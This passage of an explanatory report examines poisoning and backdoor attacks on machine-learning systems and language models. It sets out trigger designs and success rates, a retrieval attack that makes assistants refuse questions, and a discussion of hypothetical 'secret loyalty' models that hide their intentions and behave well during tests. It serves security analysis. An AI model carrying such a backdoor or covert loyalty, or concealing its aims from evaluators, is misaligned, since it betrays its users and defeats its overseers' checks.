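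unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that Podqi classed 718 web domains as "risky", of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. A shopper who follows a link to a dead domain today finds nothing to buy, but somebody could buy the domain later and open a fake shop there. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop (about 5% of all answers), 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned about it.

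Podqi also has a commercial interest in the problem, and one of the brands it tested is a client, according to Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026). Podqi wrote the questions itself, so the rates may not match what ordinary shoppers see.

Some fake shops may have appeared in chatbots' answers because their owners wrote pages for chatbots to find, which would be a steering attack. Others may have used ordinary tricks to rank well in search engines and affected chatbots only as a side effect. A chatbot may also have picked a poor source without being manipulated. This is a likely explanation for many of the dead domains, since they currently earn nobody any money. Podqi recorded which sites appeared, but its analysts couldn't explain even the differences between the three chatbots, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*.

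The pattern of errors looks much like the one Alyukov and colleagues found. Large brands had about half the rate of risky sites. Questions about regional websites had the highest rate, 16%, and chatbots listed local shops for brands that have none. A question with no correct address to find is a data void, and a fake shop with a country's name in its address looks like a good match.

The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had an official website, Landymore reports in *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*. Scammers copied the brand's site, and by June two of the copies were among the sources of a ChatGPT answer. The scammers clearly meant to deceive shoppers, but it is unknown whether they also meant to influence ChatGPT, because a copied shop would attract people from ordinary search engines too. OpenAI said it had removed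 the copies from its search index, a remedy that works whatever the scammers intended.

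## Steering outputs through training data

A model that has learned from poisoned training data keeps giving the attacker's answers, even after the data is gone, until somebody retrains or replaces the model. Deleting a planted web page, by contrast, stops it from influencing a chatbot's later searches. A flexible model can learn wrong answers for a few chosen cases and still be right everywhere else.

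### How a model learns one wrong answer

Suppose the payment screen's training data include 40 payments that share an unusual combination of features, all of them fraudulent. Attacker B adds 60 more payments with the same features, labelled honest. The model can't tell these 100 payments apart, so it gives them all the same probability of fraud, *p*. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, they contribute

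> −40 log *p* − 60 log(1 − *p*)

to the sum that training minimises. This is smallest at *p* = 0.4. If the screen holds a payment only when the probability of fraud is above 0.5, it will pass every future payment of this type.

Every other payment adds its own term to the sum. A model flexible enough to treat B's type separately can keep those terms as small as before, so its outputs for other payments hardly change. A linear model usually can't do this.

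### From one case to a group

In the narrowest form of targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a particular input, such as one photograph, and adds training examples that make the model misclassify it. The attacker doesn't have to alter the photograph later, but must know in advance exactly which one it will be. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks on neural networks trained from scratch need around 50 poisoned examples for a single target, and that the effect doesn't extend to new cases.

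Developers usually measure accuracy on a test set of examples held out of training. The attacker's photograph is unlikely to be among them. Even if it were, the attack would add one error, which would lower accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images.

B wants new fraudulent payments to pass every day and can't list them all in advance. Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that suits this goal. It targets a whole subpopulation, including cases that don't exist yet. They measured its effects with two quantities:

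> target damage = increase in the error rate inside the group
>
> collateral damage = increase in the error rate outside the group

The attacker wants the first to be large and the second to be close to zero. The attack is the narrow one on one photograph if the group contains a single case, and availability poisoning if the group contains every case.

The attacker in these experiments could add training examples but couldn't change existing ones, and didn't know the model's weights or the actual training data. The attacker did have separate data from the same source and enough computing power to train a similar model. To pick a group, the attacker either chose examples that shared recorded features, such as education, race and gender in census records, or trained a model and looked for clusters of examples that the model represented similarly. The attacker then added examples from the group,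 all with the same wrong label.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 126 poisoned examples produced a 74% error rate in one group, while accuracy outside the group stayed close to normal. The poisoned examples amounted to about 0.5% of the 25,000 images the model trained on.

The 74% figure describes one vulnerable group, and most groups were harder to attack. In an experiment that used census records to predict income, the attacker added one poisoned example for each existing example in the targeted group. The error rate rose by 46.7 percentage points in the most vulnerable group, but by an average of 14.8 points across the ten most vulnerable. These groups had between 10 and 100 members, so the figures for single groups are noisy.

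The damage depended heavily on how the attacker chose the groups. The error rate in the five most vulnerable groups rose by an average of 18.7 points when the attacker clustered CIFAR-10 images by their raw pixels, and by up to 32.7 points when the attacker used a trained network's representations of them instead. This fits the example of the 100 payments, because a model can most easily change its answer for a group that it already treats as separate.

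A held-out test set contains members of the group, but the overall score can hide their errors. With 100 clusters of equal size, an increase of 30 percentage points in one cluster's error rate lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. An analyst who scored that cluster separately as a slice, or defined subset of cases, would see the problem clearly, but it is hard to know which of the many possible slices to measure.

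### Why filtering can't always prevent the attack

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence against subpopulation attacks can fully protect a model that makes local decisions. One such model is *k*-nearest neighbours, which classifies each case by a vote among the *k* most similar training examples. An attacker who adds enough wrongly labelled examples to one region wins the votes there without changing votes elsewhere, which involve different examples.

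A filter may not help, because the same training data can arise in two ways. B may have added 60 false records, or 60 of the 100 payments may really have been honest. Any procedure that uses only those data must treat both cases the same way. If it discards the 60 records, it stops B in the first case but wrongly holds honest customers' payments in the second.

This result has limits. Neural networks don't make purely local decisions, so Jagielski and colleagues relied on experiments for them, and found clear weaknesses in existing defences such as TRIM and SEVER. The company may also have information outside the training data. For example, it could check who supplied the 60 records, or ask staff to investigate some of the payments.

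### Adding a trigger

A backdoor lets the attacker choose later which cases the model will get wrong, by adding a trigger to them. For B, the trigger might be an odd but valid entry in a payment's reference field.

A backdoor is harder to find with a test set than a poisoned subpopulation is. Ordinary test cases don't contain the trigger, so the model can score normally overall and on every subgroup. But the attacker normally needs some control over later inputs as well as the training data.

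Backdoor attacks can now work with a small share of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion parameters (learned weights). In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues wrote that these attacks needed a fairly large share, such as 10% or 20%.

| | One chosen case | Subpopulation | Backdoor |
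|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Some training data | Some training data | Some training data and, usually, later inputs |
| What the attacker must know in advance | The exact case | What the group has in common | The trigger |
| Which later cases go wrong | That case | Most or some of the group, including new members | Inputs that contain the trigger |
| What an ordinary held-out test set shows | Almost certainly nothing | A small fall in accuracy, concentrated in one slice | Nothing, unless the trigger occurs by chance |

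### Poisoning one task of a language model

With a language model, the targeted group can be a task, such as writing poems. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few training examples could make a model insert a chosen word into its answers on one task and nowhere else. They used years, animals, places and people's names, though a real attacker might choose a company's name.

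Researchers fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples of a target task. In some versions the poisoned answers contained a fixed word, such as "Guatemala", and in others any word from a category, such as the countries of Central America. A separate language model wrote these answers, and another scored how natural they were, so that the planted word wouldn't stand out.

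In the main results, which cover poems of medium length, the planted word or category appeared in an average of 38.8% of poems. With the most effective settings for each model, the rate was above 70% for 11 of the 12 models, and the highest was 91.5%. On unrelated tasks, the models produced the planted content in an average of 0.47% of answers, a rate Sun and colleagues call spillover. Two models averaged more than 1.3%, and the highest rate for any model and setting was 6.6%.

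The poisoned models' scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning differed from the original models' scores by one percentage point on average, and by at most 3.4 points. A developer who checked only these scores would have little reason to suspect poisoning, but someone who read 20 of the poems might notice that most mentioned Guatemala.

The attack's success rate rose from 26.0% when each poisoned answer contained a fixed word once to 57.7% when it contained the word five times. With a single mention, the rate fell as answers got longer, from 33.7% at about 100 words to 11.4% at about 1,000 words.

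The models also sometimes produced words that weren't in the poisoned examples. When the attack used a category of years, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39. With people's names, though, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Filtering out the exact words an attacker used may therefore miss some of the outputs the attack causes.

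The training method made an even larger difference. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when the researchers updated all of the model's weights. The attack also did worse on two story-writing tasks, with average success rates of 22.0% and 12.3%.

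Every poem in the training set was poisoned, because the ordinary examples came from other tasks, and this probably helped the attacker. This is like B having 60 false records and no genuine ones in the payment example. A real training set might contain hundreds of ordinary poems, and ten poisoned ones might then have much less effect.

### Bias carried by harmless-looking text

Someone inspecting the PoisonForge training data could at least find the planted word. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from text generated by another model, even though the text seems unrelated to that trait. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use this effect to pass on a chosen social stereotype.

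The researchers first weakened a "teacher" model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on about 6,000 examples of risky advice about extreme sports. They then told the teacher to treat a stereotype as fact, for instance that poor people are lazy, and to write stories or computer code on unrelated subjects. They removed every text that mentioned the stereotyped group, first with a keyword search and then with another language model. Finally, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining texts, which for the stories numbered at most 3,700 per stereotype.

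The student models became much more biased. In the open-ended test, Cho and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model questions about each group and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were biased.

| Stereotype | Biased answers before fine-tuning | Biased answers after fine-tuning | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 20.4% | 46.8% | 26.4 |
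| Black people are athletic rather than intelligent | 20.4% | 70.0% | 49.6 |
| Poor people are lazy | 18.8% | 80.4% | 61.6 |

The effect was also fairly specific. On a multiple-choice test of social bias, the Llama student's bias score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while its average score for other religious groups fell by 3.0.

Two safety filters flagged some of the training stories for violence or other dark themes, but none for the stereotype the researchers had planted. Ordinary content filters are unsuited to detecting this attack because each story is harmless when read alone.

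The attack depends on several conditions. Students became less biased when the teacher still had its normal safety training. Mathematical problems passed on almost no bias, perhaps because their solutions leave little room for variation in style. The attack was also stronger when teacher and student came from the same family of models. The Mistral student's bias score rose by an average of 19.3 points with stories from its own family and 6.6 with stories from Llama. Stories from Llama slightly reduced OLMo's bias.

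It is also unclear whether an attacker could plant any preference they chose this way. When Cho and colleagues tried to plant the reverse of each stereotype, for example that poor people are diligent, the share of biased answers changed by less than 5 points. They argue that this is because fine-tuning mainly amplifies associations the model already learned from its original training data. If so, creating a preference for an unknown company may be much harder.

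Cho and colleagues write that performance on three standard benchmarks changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. This needs checking, because the changes reported for one benchmark, MBPP, are all between 0.03 and 0.05 points. MBPP has fewer than 1,000 programming problems, so one answer changes a model's score by more than 0.1 points. Averaging several models could produce such small changes. But the researchers could also have mislabelled fractions as percentage points. If so, the largest fall, on a science test, would be 12 points, which people would probably notice.

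Evidence from medicine also suggests that benchmarks can miss false information in training data. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues, language models trained on data containing a small amount of medical misinformation became more likely to make harmful medical claims. They still scored about as well as models trained on clean data on standard medical benchmarks. Such benchmarks can detect the false claims only if their questions cover them.

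### A trigger that the victim supplies

Backdoors are less convenient if the attacker has to insert a trigger into somebody else's input. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in an attack on a code model, a language model that helps to write software. The trigger is the formatting of the programmer's existing code. Many programmers supply it themselves because their projects use automatic tools to enforce a particular layout, which changes things like line breaks but not what the program does.

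The attacker in this study fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. This requires much more control than slipping a few examples into another developer's training data. The researchers first trained the model to recognise formatting styles in real code, then trained it on pairs of examples, with insecure code after the trigger style and secure code otherwise.

The first row below is for a model with 32 billion parameters and one type of weakness, improper input validation, in which a program accepts data without checking it properly. The other rows show how much the result depended on the code and the weakness.

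| Weakness and test code | Insecure code with the trigger | Insecure code without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation, real programs chosen for relevance | 90.9% | 5.8% |
| Input validation, randomly chosen real programs | 46.8% | 1.4% |
| SQL injection, real programs chosen for relevance | 35.3% | 1.1% |
| SQL injection, randomly chosen real programs | 1.0% | 0.0% |

SQL injection is a weakness that lets outsiders insert commands into a database query. The original model produced insecure code 3.4% of the time on the programs in the first row. The poisoned model was therefore slightly less safe than the original even without the trigger.

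Telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference. In a separate test on artificial programs, it produced code with the input-validation weakness 94.9% of the time with or without that instruction.

The poisoned model's scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell from 85.4 to 80.0 and from 90.5 to 83.6. These drops of 5.4 and 6.9 points are larger than the "less than a 5% drop" in the paper's abstract, and a careful buyer might notice them. But the benchmarks measure whether a program works, and insecure code often does. A user could also mistake the lower scores for a normal side effect of fine-tuning.

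The attack has another weakness. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL, a widely used program for finding security flaws, both to select the training examples and to decide which code counted as insecure. A company that ran CodeQL on its finished software with the same settings would therefore catch every success in the table. The danger is greater for companies that don't scan their code, or for flaws that their scanner doesn't recognise.

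### How far the experiments resemble real attacks

In all of these language-model studies, the attacker had considerable control. In PoisonForge, the attacker wrote every example of the target task. Cho and colleagues assumed that the victim would fine-tune only on the attacker's text, and in Poison with Style the attacker did all of the fine-tuning. These assumptions suit a company that downloads a ready-made dataset or model from a stranger. They apply less well to a large developer that mixes data from many sources.

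An outsider who tries to poison such a developer's pre-training data has to post text on the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it changes the model in the intended way. The smaller datasets used later in training are mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider. But if a company trains on its users' ratings, for example, outsiders could give high ratings to the kind of answer they want.

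The results also may not apply well to the largest commercial models. Size made little difference in PoisonForge, but its models had at most 32 billion parameters. Tran and colleagues also planted their backdoor in a 70-billion-parameter model, though they again controlled its fine-tuning. When Cho and colleagues tried their attack on Qwen3-32B, the bias score for Muslims rose by 11 points with stories from Qwen3 and 23 with stories from Llama. The scores for the other three stereotypes changed little or fell. The original Qwen3 almost always answered "unknown" when a question lacked the necessary information, so its safety training may have protected it, or the test may just have measured its bias poorly.

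Evidence from deployed systems is scarce. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks are "already happening in the wild", and their example comes from an article co-written by a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. By their account, he placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on, which let users get around the model's safety restrictions. Confirming this would require showing that the text entered the training data and that the model would have resisted the same prompts without it. Even if the account is accurate, the attack made jailbreaks easier and didn't bias answers given to unsuspecting users.

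### Secret loyalties

Some researchers worry about a more ambitious attack that makes a model serve a particular person, company or government while appearing to serve its users. Banerjee and Aarne call this a sophisticated secret loyalty and distinguish it from two simpler problems, basic backdoors and systematic ideological bias. They consider ideological bias, such as a consistent preference for one government's views, fairly easy to detect because it shows up whenever someone asks about the subject.

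A model with a secret loyalty would look for opportunities to help its sponsor in many different situations, without needing a trigger. It would adapt its plans and avoid behaving suspiciously during tests. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe threat in the long term. They regard foreign states as the most likely to attack AI systems in general, but also warn about executives at AI companies. A chief executive may be able to override security controls and explain away unusual access, and could use a loyal model to influence policy or public debate.

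Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that existing models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation needed to scheme for somebody else. They forecast that models might acquire these abilities in the near future, but they didn't demonstrate a model with a secret loyalty. They cite experiments in which models hid their intentions or pretended to share their developers' goals. Those experiments are relevant to whether a disloyal model could avoid detection, but no outside attacker had given the models a sponsor to serve.

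The attacks researchers have demonstrated on language models are much narrower than a secret loyalty. A model that recommends its owner's products a little too often would require no scheming and would be closer to these attacks. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the same poisoning methods might have far more serious effects on a more capable model, because the main difference between a basic backdoor and a secret loyalty is the model's own ability. They are unsure whether an outsider could plant such a loyalty through public web pages, since that method may not give precise enough control over the model's behaviour.

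## Cases that fit both categories or neither

Some attacks are hard to classify because they use steering to achieve denial of service, or the reverse. An attacker may make a filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off, or take a fraud detector offline so that fraud gets through. Attacks that hide a mechanism for months and then cause an obvious failure are also hard to classify.

### A spam filter that blocks honest mail

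SpamBayes is an email filter that learns from messages already labeled as spam or legitimate. It scores each word by how strongly it indicates spam, combines the scores in a message, and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure. In a 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues reported two poisoning attacks on the filter. In both, the filter retrains on the attacker's emails, which are correctly labeled as spam.

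In the dictionary attack, the attacker's emails contain a huge range of ordinary words. The retrained filter associates these words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. The table shows the results when about ten attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000 messages.

| Words in the attack emails | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Legitimate mail labelled unsure | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
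|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word (a theoretical limit) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The last column improves under attack. Someone who tracked only how much spam the filter caught would think it had got better.

The user is likely to notice the missing mail, and the attacker may be counting on that. Barreno and colleagues expect a user who keeps losing legitimate messages to disable the filter, which would let the attacker's advertisements through. They didn't test this on real users, but it is plausible. The immediate effect is denial of service, while the spammer's final aim is the same as in an ordinary evasion attack. A vandal who only wanted to disrupt somebody's email could send the same ten messages, and the training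 data would not show which of the two had sent them.

The focused attack blocks one expected message, such as a customer's order to a competitor. The attacker guesses words that the order will contain and puts them in the attack emails. When the attacker guessed every word, again controlling 1% of the training data, the filter labelled 86% of the target messages spam and 14% unsure. When the attacker guessed half the words, the filter labelled 23% spam and 71% unsure. Barreno and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that users still see messages marked unsure, so in the second case the attack would hide fewer than a quarter of its targets.

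An attack that makes a filter block a particular message fits both categories, because it steers the filter's verdict in order to deny service to that message. The merchant who gets a payment-screening system to hold a competitor's payments is a similar case. Blocking a message works best if the recipient never notices, and the sender may be the first to suspect something, when no reply comes.

Barreno and colleagues call both the dictionary attack and the focused attack availability attacks because both cause false positives, but a defence that stops one may not stop the other. Nelson's method, which rejects training examples that make the filter less accurate, removed every dictionary email but only 7% to 25% of the focused ones. A dictionary email makes the filter misclassify many of the test messages used to measure accuracy, while a focused email may not affect any of them.

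### Defences that learn to block honest traffic

Autograph is a tool that writes rules to block computer worms. It looks for machines that behave as if they were infected, then for patterns in the traffic they send. Barreno and colleagues describe Chung and Mok's "allergy attack" on it. The attacker's machine acts infected and sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests to some service. Autograph then learns a rule that also matches the legitimate requests, and so blocks the service's honest users.

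Those users will notice that they can't reach the service, but the network's administrator may see only a new rule against a worm, which is what Autograph is designed to produce. Unlike a flood, the block can continue after the attacker stops sending traffic, because the rule stays in place.

This attack is better classified as denial of service, because the rule is useful to the attacker only for keeping people out. It could also be called steering, since the attacker influences the rule's content. The denial of service affects the blocked service, while Autograph itself keeps running at its normal speed.

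Two attacks by Newsome and colleagues, which Barreno and colleagues also describe, show that similar methods can serve different goals. Both target Polygraph, another tool that learns to recognise worms, by adding irrelevant features to the worm samples it learns from. One type of learning algorithm then requires those features for a match, so it misses later copies of the worm that lack them. Another type counts the features alone as signs of a worm, so it blocks legitimate traffic that contains them. The first result is an integrity violation and the second is denial of service.

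### An assistant that declines to answer

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches a collection of documents for those closest to a user's question, and a language model answers from the results. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that one planted document can make such a system refuse to answer a chosen question. They wrote the document so that the search would select it, then adjusted its wording by trial and error until the system stopped answering.

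Researchers tested an attack that plants documents in a collection to stop an assistant from answering chosen questions. They tested six open models on 100 questions from each of two large collections, one of Wikipedia pages and one of general web pages. The attack blocked answers to 28% to 73% of the questions that the assistant had previously answered, depending mainly on the model. The search never returned a planted document for any other question in the test, so the rest of the service was unaffected.

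The attacker has to know the exact wording of the question and be able to edit the document many times. Finding a document that worked took an average of 160 rounds with 32 variants each, or about 5,000 queries. An attentive operator could notice that many if the attacker sent them to the real system. Documents designed for one of the six models worked on another at most 19% of the time. In a small direct test on three commercial models from 2024, the attack blocked answers to 3, 1 and 3 out of ten questions, though newer models may behave differently.

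Shafran and colleagues call the attack denial of service, which describes its immediate effect well because the user gets no usable answer. Their examples of attackers include a business owner who wants to suppress bad reviews and a person who wants to hide a criminal record. These attackers want someone to choose the business or hire the person without seeing the reviews or the record, and they don't care whether the assistant is available.

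A refusal can also mislead. In one test, the assistant replied that its documents did not mention how many seasons a television series had, though it had answered the question before the researchers planted their document. If the number was in the other documents, the reply was false as well as unhelpful. An employer who asks about an applicant's criminal record and is told there is "no information" might conclude that the applicant has none.

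When an attack makes an assistant refuse a question, the user sees the refusal but has little reason to suspect an attack, since assistants often decline to answer. The refusal also contains no claim for a fact-checker to check. Models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, perhaps because they refuse more readily. The attack is best classified as denial of service because it keeps the question from being answered, with a separate note that the attacker may be trying to influence a decision.

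### A hidden trigger that produces gibberish

A backdoor suits steering because it stays hidden and gives the attacker control over particular outputs, but it can also break a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This is the 250-document experiment cited by Banerjee and Aarne, and it was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

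The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or 420,000 tokens out of about 260 billion. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

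Souly and colleagues measured the trigger's effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered an increase of 50 a noticeable deterioration, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

A backdoor can make a model output random characters when it encounters a trigger. A developer would be unlikely to find the trigger with ordinary tests, but a user who got a page of random characters would notice immediately. Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on websites to make models unusable whenever they retrieve pages from those sites. That would be denial of service, even though NIST's 2025 taxonomy associates backdoors in predictive models with integrity violations.

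The same paper describes two related experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Whether this denies service depends on whether the user can read German. In the other, poisoned fine-tuning data made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, which NIST calls misuse enablement. In both experiments, as in the gibberish one, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

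It is unclear whether these results extend to larger models. The gibberish tests used models straight from pre-training, and a real attacker's trigger would have to survive the fine-tuning that turns such a model into a chatbot. The trigger in the language-switching models slowly lost its effect when the researchers continued to train them on clean data. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, because someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

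### Outages that cause errors, and errors that cause outages

If the payment screen fails open, the company releases payments unchecked while the screen is down, so Attacker A's two-hour outage also lets fraud through. About 83 of the 8,300 payments that arrive in that time are fraudulent, and a working screen would have caught about 75 of them. Attacker B, who gets 18 extra frauds a day past the screen, needs about four days to do as much damage.

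Attacker A gains from this only if some of the fraudulent payments are A's own. A fraudster who knew the screen failed open could prepare several hundred payments and submit them all during the outage. If the screen failed closed, the fraudster would get nothing.

The screen makes no decision in this attack, so it hasn't made a wrong one, but the payment system around it has accepted fraudulent payments, which is what B wants. The attack is denial of service against the screen and an integrity violation in the payment system. Staff will notice the outage within minutes, but they may not learn about the fraud until customers complain days later. If they record the incident only as an outage, they might consider it over once screening resumes.

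The dictionary attack on SpamBayes follows a similar plan, but it depends on the user switching the filter off, whereas the payment company has already decided what happens when its screen fails.

A steering attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay led to an outage. In March 2016, users got Tay to post offensive messages on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. This was steering because the users got the outputs they wanted, and the posts were visible to anyone on Twitter. Everyone else then lost access to the chatbot, though because of Microsoft's decision rather than a technical failure.

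Many of the users who attacked Tay probably wanted amusement or attention. If some hoped to force Microsoft to withdraw it, they were using the offensive posts to deny service. The posts would look the same in either case. Steering is still the better classification because it describes what Tay did under the attack, and the shutdown should be recorded as a consequence.

### Sabotage that looks like normal operation

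Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers, didn't attack a machine-learning system, but it is a well-known example of sabotage hidden behind false data. According to the researchers who analysed it, the worm tried to damage a uranium enrichment plant by changing the speed of its centrifuges while replaying earlier, normal readings to the monitoring systems. Operators could see that centrifuges were failing, but their screens showed no sign of the cause. Anyone classifying the attack has to specify which system they mean, because the monitoring data lost integrity while the plant lost working machines.

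In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) studied hard-to-detect sabotage of a world model, which predicts what will happen next if a robot or simulated character takes a given action. A planner uses these predictions to choose actions. Developers may fine-tune the model on newly recorded movements. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's weights and could change the recorded outcome in at most 10% of 5,000 such records.

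The attacker first searches for a world model that stays close to reality but would lead the planner to make poor decisions. The attacker then alters the records so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model in that direction, keeping each change about as large as the model's normal prediction errors.

The table shows four of the 12 tasks. Higher scores are better. "Data deviation" is the average relative difference between the recorded outcomes and a clean model's predictions. "Model deviation" is the relative difference between the model's own predictions and what actually happens.

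| Task | Score, clean → poisoned | Data deviation, clean → poisoned | Model deviation, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking humanoid | 868 → 775 | 0.090 → 0.090 | 0.092 → 0.110 |
| Running dog | 637 → 478 | 0.051 → 0.052 | 0.052 → 0.064 |
| Running cheetah | 838 → 806 | 0.028 → 0.034 | 0.026 → 0.036 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 → 1,641 | 0.080 → 0.081 | 0.080 → 0.171 |

Across all 12 tasks, the average score fell by 4% to 25%. In two of the tasks, random changes to the records lowered the average score more than carefully planned ones did. On one of these, the pushing task, random changes lowered it by 308 points and planned ones by 143.

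The attack would have been hard to detect by inspecting the data before training. On the pushing task, a CUSUM detector did hardly better than chance when the attacker prioritized stealth, but much better against a more aggressive version. The model deviation is easier to see, and it more than doubled on the same task. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. But by the time an operator can measure the deviation, the robot is already acting on bad predictions.

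This attack fits neither working definition well. The attacker wants worse performance in general, not any particular output, so the attack isn't steering. But a simulated humanoid that scores 775 instead of 868 can still walk, so its owner hasn't lost the service either. The attacker's aim makes the attack closest to denial of service, and an analyst could describe its effect as "degraded but usable". An operator with a reliable score from clean training could notice the decline, but might blame it on the new training data or an unlucky training run.

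### Poisoned detectors in industrial plants

The NIST taxonomy lists one attack on industrial detectors as availability poisoning, though it looks much more like steering. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) carried out an attack matching NIST's description in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. The detector they attacked was a neural network that learned to reproduce normal sensor readings and raised an alarm when the real readings stayed too far from its reproductions.

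An attacker who controls one sensor sends readings that are slightly abnormal, but not enough for the anomaly detector to raise an alarm. Each time the operator retrains the detector on these readings, it accepts slightly more abnormal ones. Eventually it accepts the false reading the attacker planned from the start, such as a low water level for a full tank, and the tank overflows.

Kravchik and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on simulated versions of seven attacks from a water treatment testbed. When the detector examined very short stretches of data, the simpler of their two methods succeeded for all seven attacks, with between 1 and 11 poisoned samples. When it examined longer stretches, the method failed for one attack and needed up to 39 samples for the others. A lower alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about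 the detector, including when the operator would retrain it.

In one study, an attack counted as successful only if the detector missed the planned false reading and raised no false alarms on normal data. A successful attack would therefore leave the detector's everyday behaviour intact. Standard measures such as recall, which NIST recommends for detecting availability poisoning, would reveal the attack only if the test data included the attacker's planned reading.

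This attack is better classified as an integrity violation of the detector, committed to disrupt the plant. The taxonomy's definition of availability concerns access to the detector, which still responds on time, and quite possibly nobody notices the attack before the physical damage begins. NIST's choice would make more sense if "availability" referred to the plant, because an overflowing tank or a broken pump can stop production.

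### Recording the aim and the effect separately

The next table classifies each case by its observable effects and the attacker's probable aim. The aims are partly guesses because several of these attacks exist only as experiments.

| Case | Observable effect | Likely final aim | Who notices first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, dictionary attack | Denial of service | Spam in the inbox, or disruption | The user |
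| SpamBayes, focused attack | Steering and denial of service, for one message | Keep one message from its recipient | The sender, if anyone |
| Allergy attack | Denial of service | Block a service | The service's users |
| Blocked question | Denial of service, for one question | Often to influence a decision | The user sees a refusal but no attack |
| Gibberish trigger | Denial of service once the trigger appears | Make a model unusable on certain pages | The user |
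| Flood against a screen that fails open | Denial of service at the screen, false acceptance in the payment system | Get fraudulent payments through | Staff see the outage first and the fraud later |
| Tay | Steering | Attention or amusement | Everyone |
| Stuxnet | False readings and damaged machines | Damage the plant | Operators see the damage but not its cause |
| Poisoned world model | Degraded performance | Make the system less useful | Whoever compares scores |
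| Poisoned industrial detector | Steering | Disrupt the plant | Perhaps nobody until the damage begins |

These cases show that neither stealth nor the method of attack separates the two categories. Tay was steered in public, and the gibberish trigger can go unnoticed in a model for months. Poisoning appears in seven of the ten rows, with several different effects.

Classifying attacks only by aim would group the spammer's dictionary attack with disguised spam, although the first requires retraining the filter without the poisoned emails and the second requires training it to recognize a new disguise. Classifying them only by effect would treat the fraudster's flood as an ordinary outage, and nobody would have a reason to review the payments that arrived during it.

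Classifying these attacks therefore takes two entries, one for the observable effect and one for the attacker's aim. Either entry can be "steering" or "denial of service", and each has to name the system it describes. An investigator can measure how much legitimate mail a filter blocked, but has to infer what the sender of the poisoned emails wanted. Several hundred fraudulent payments from new accounts during a two-hour outage would be good evidence that the attacker's aim was fraud. Ten emails full of dictionary words could have come from a spammer, a competitor or a vandal, so the investigator should record the aim as unknown.

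## What uptime, accuracy and drift monitoring miss

Companies that run machine-learning systems commonly track whether a system responds, how often it is right and whether its input data have changed. These checks detect many kinds of denial of service, but they may miss an attacker who steers a small number of outputs.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, puts these checks into separate categories. Operational monitoring covers whether the infrastructure provides consistent service, and functionality monitoring covers whether the system still works as intended. A company can do operational monitoring very well while doing hardly any functionality monitoring.

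### Health checks and failover

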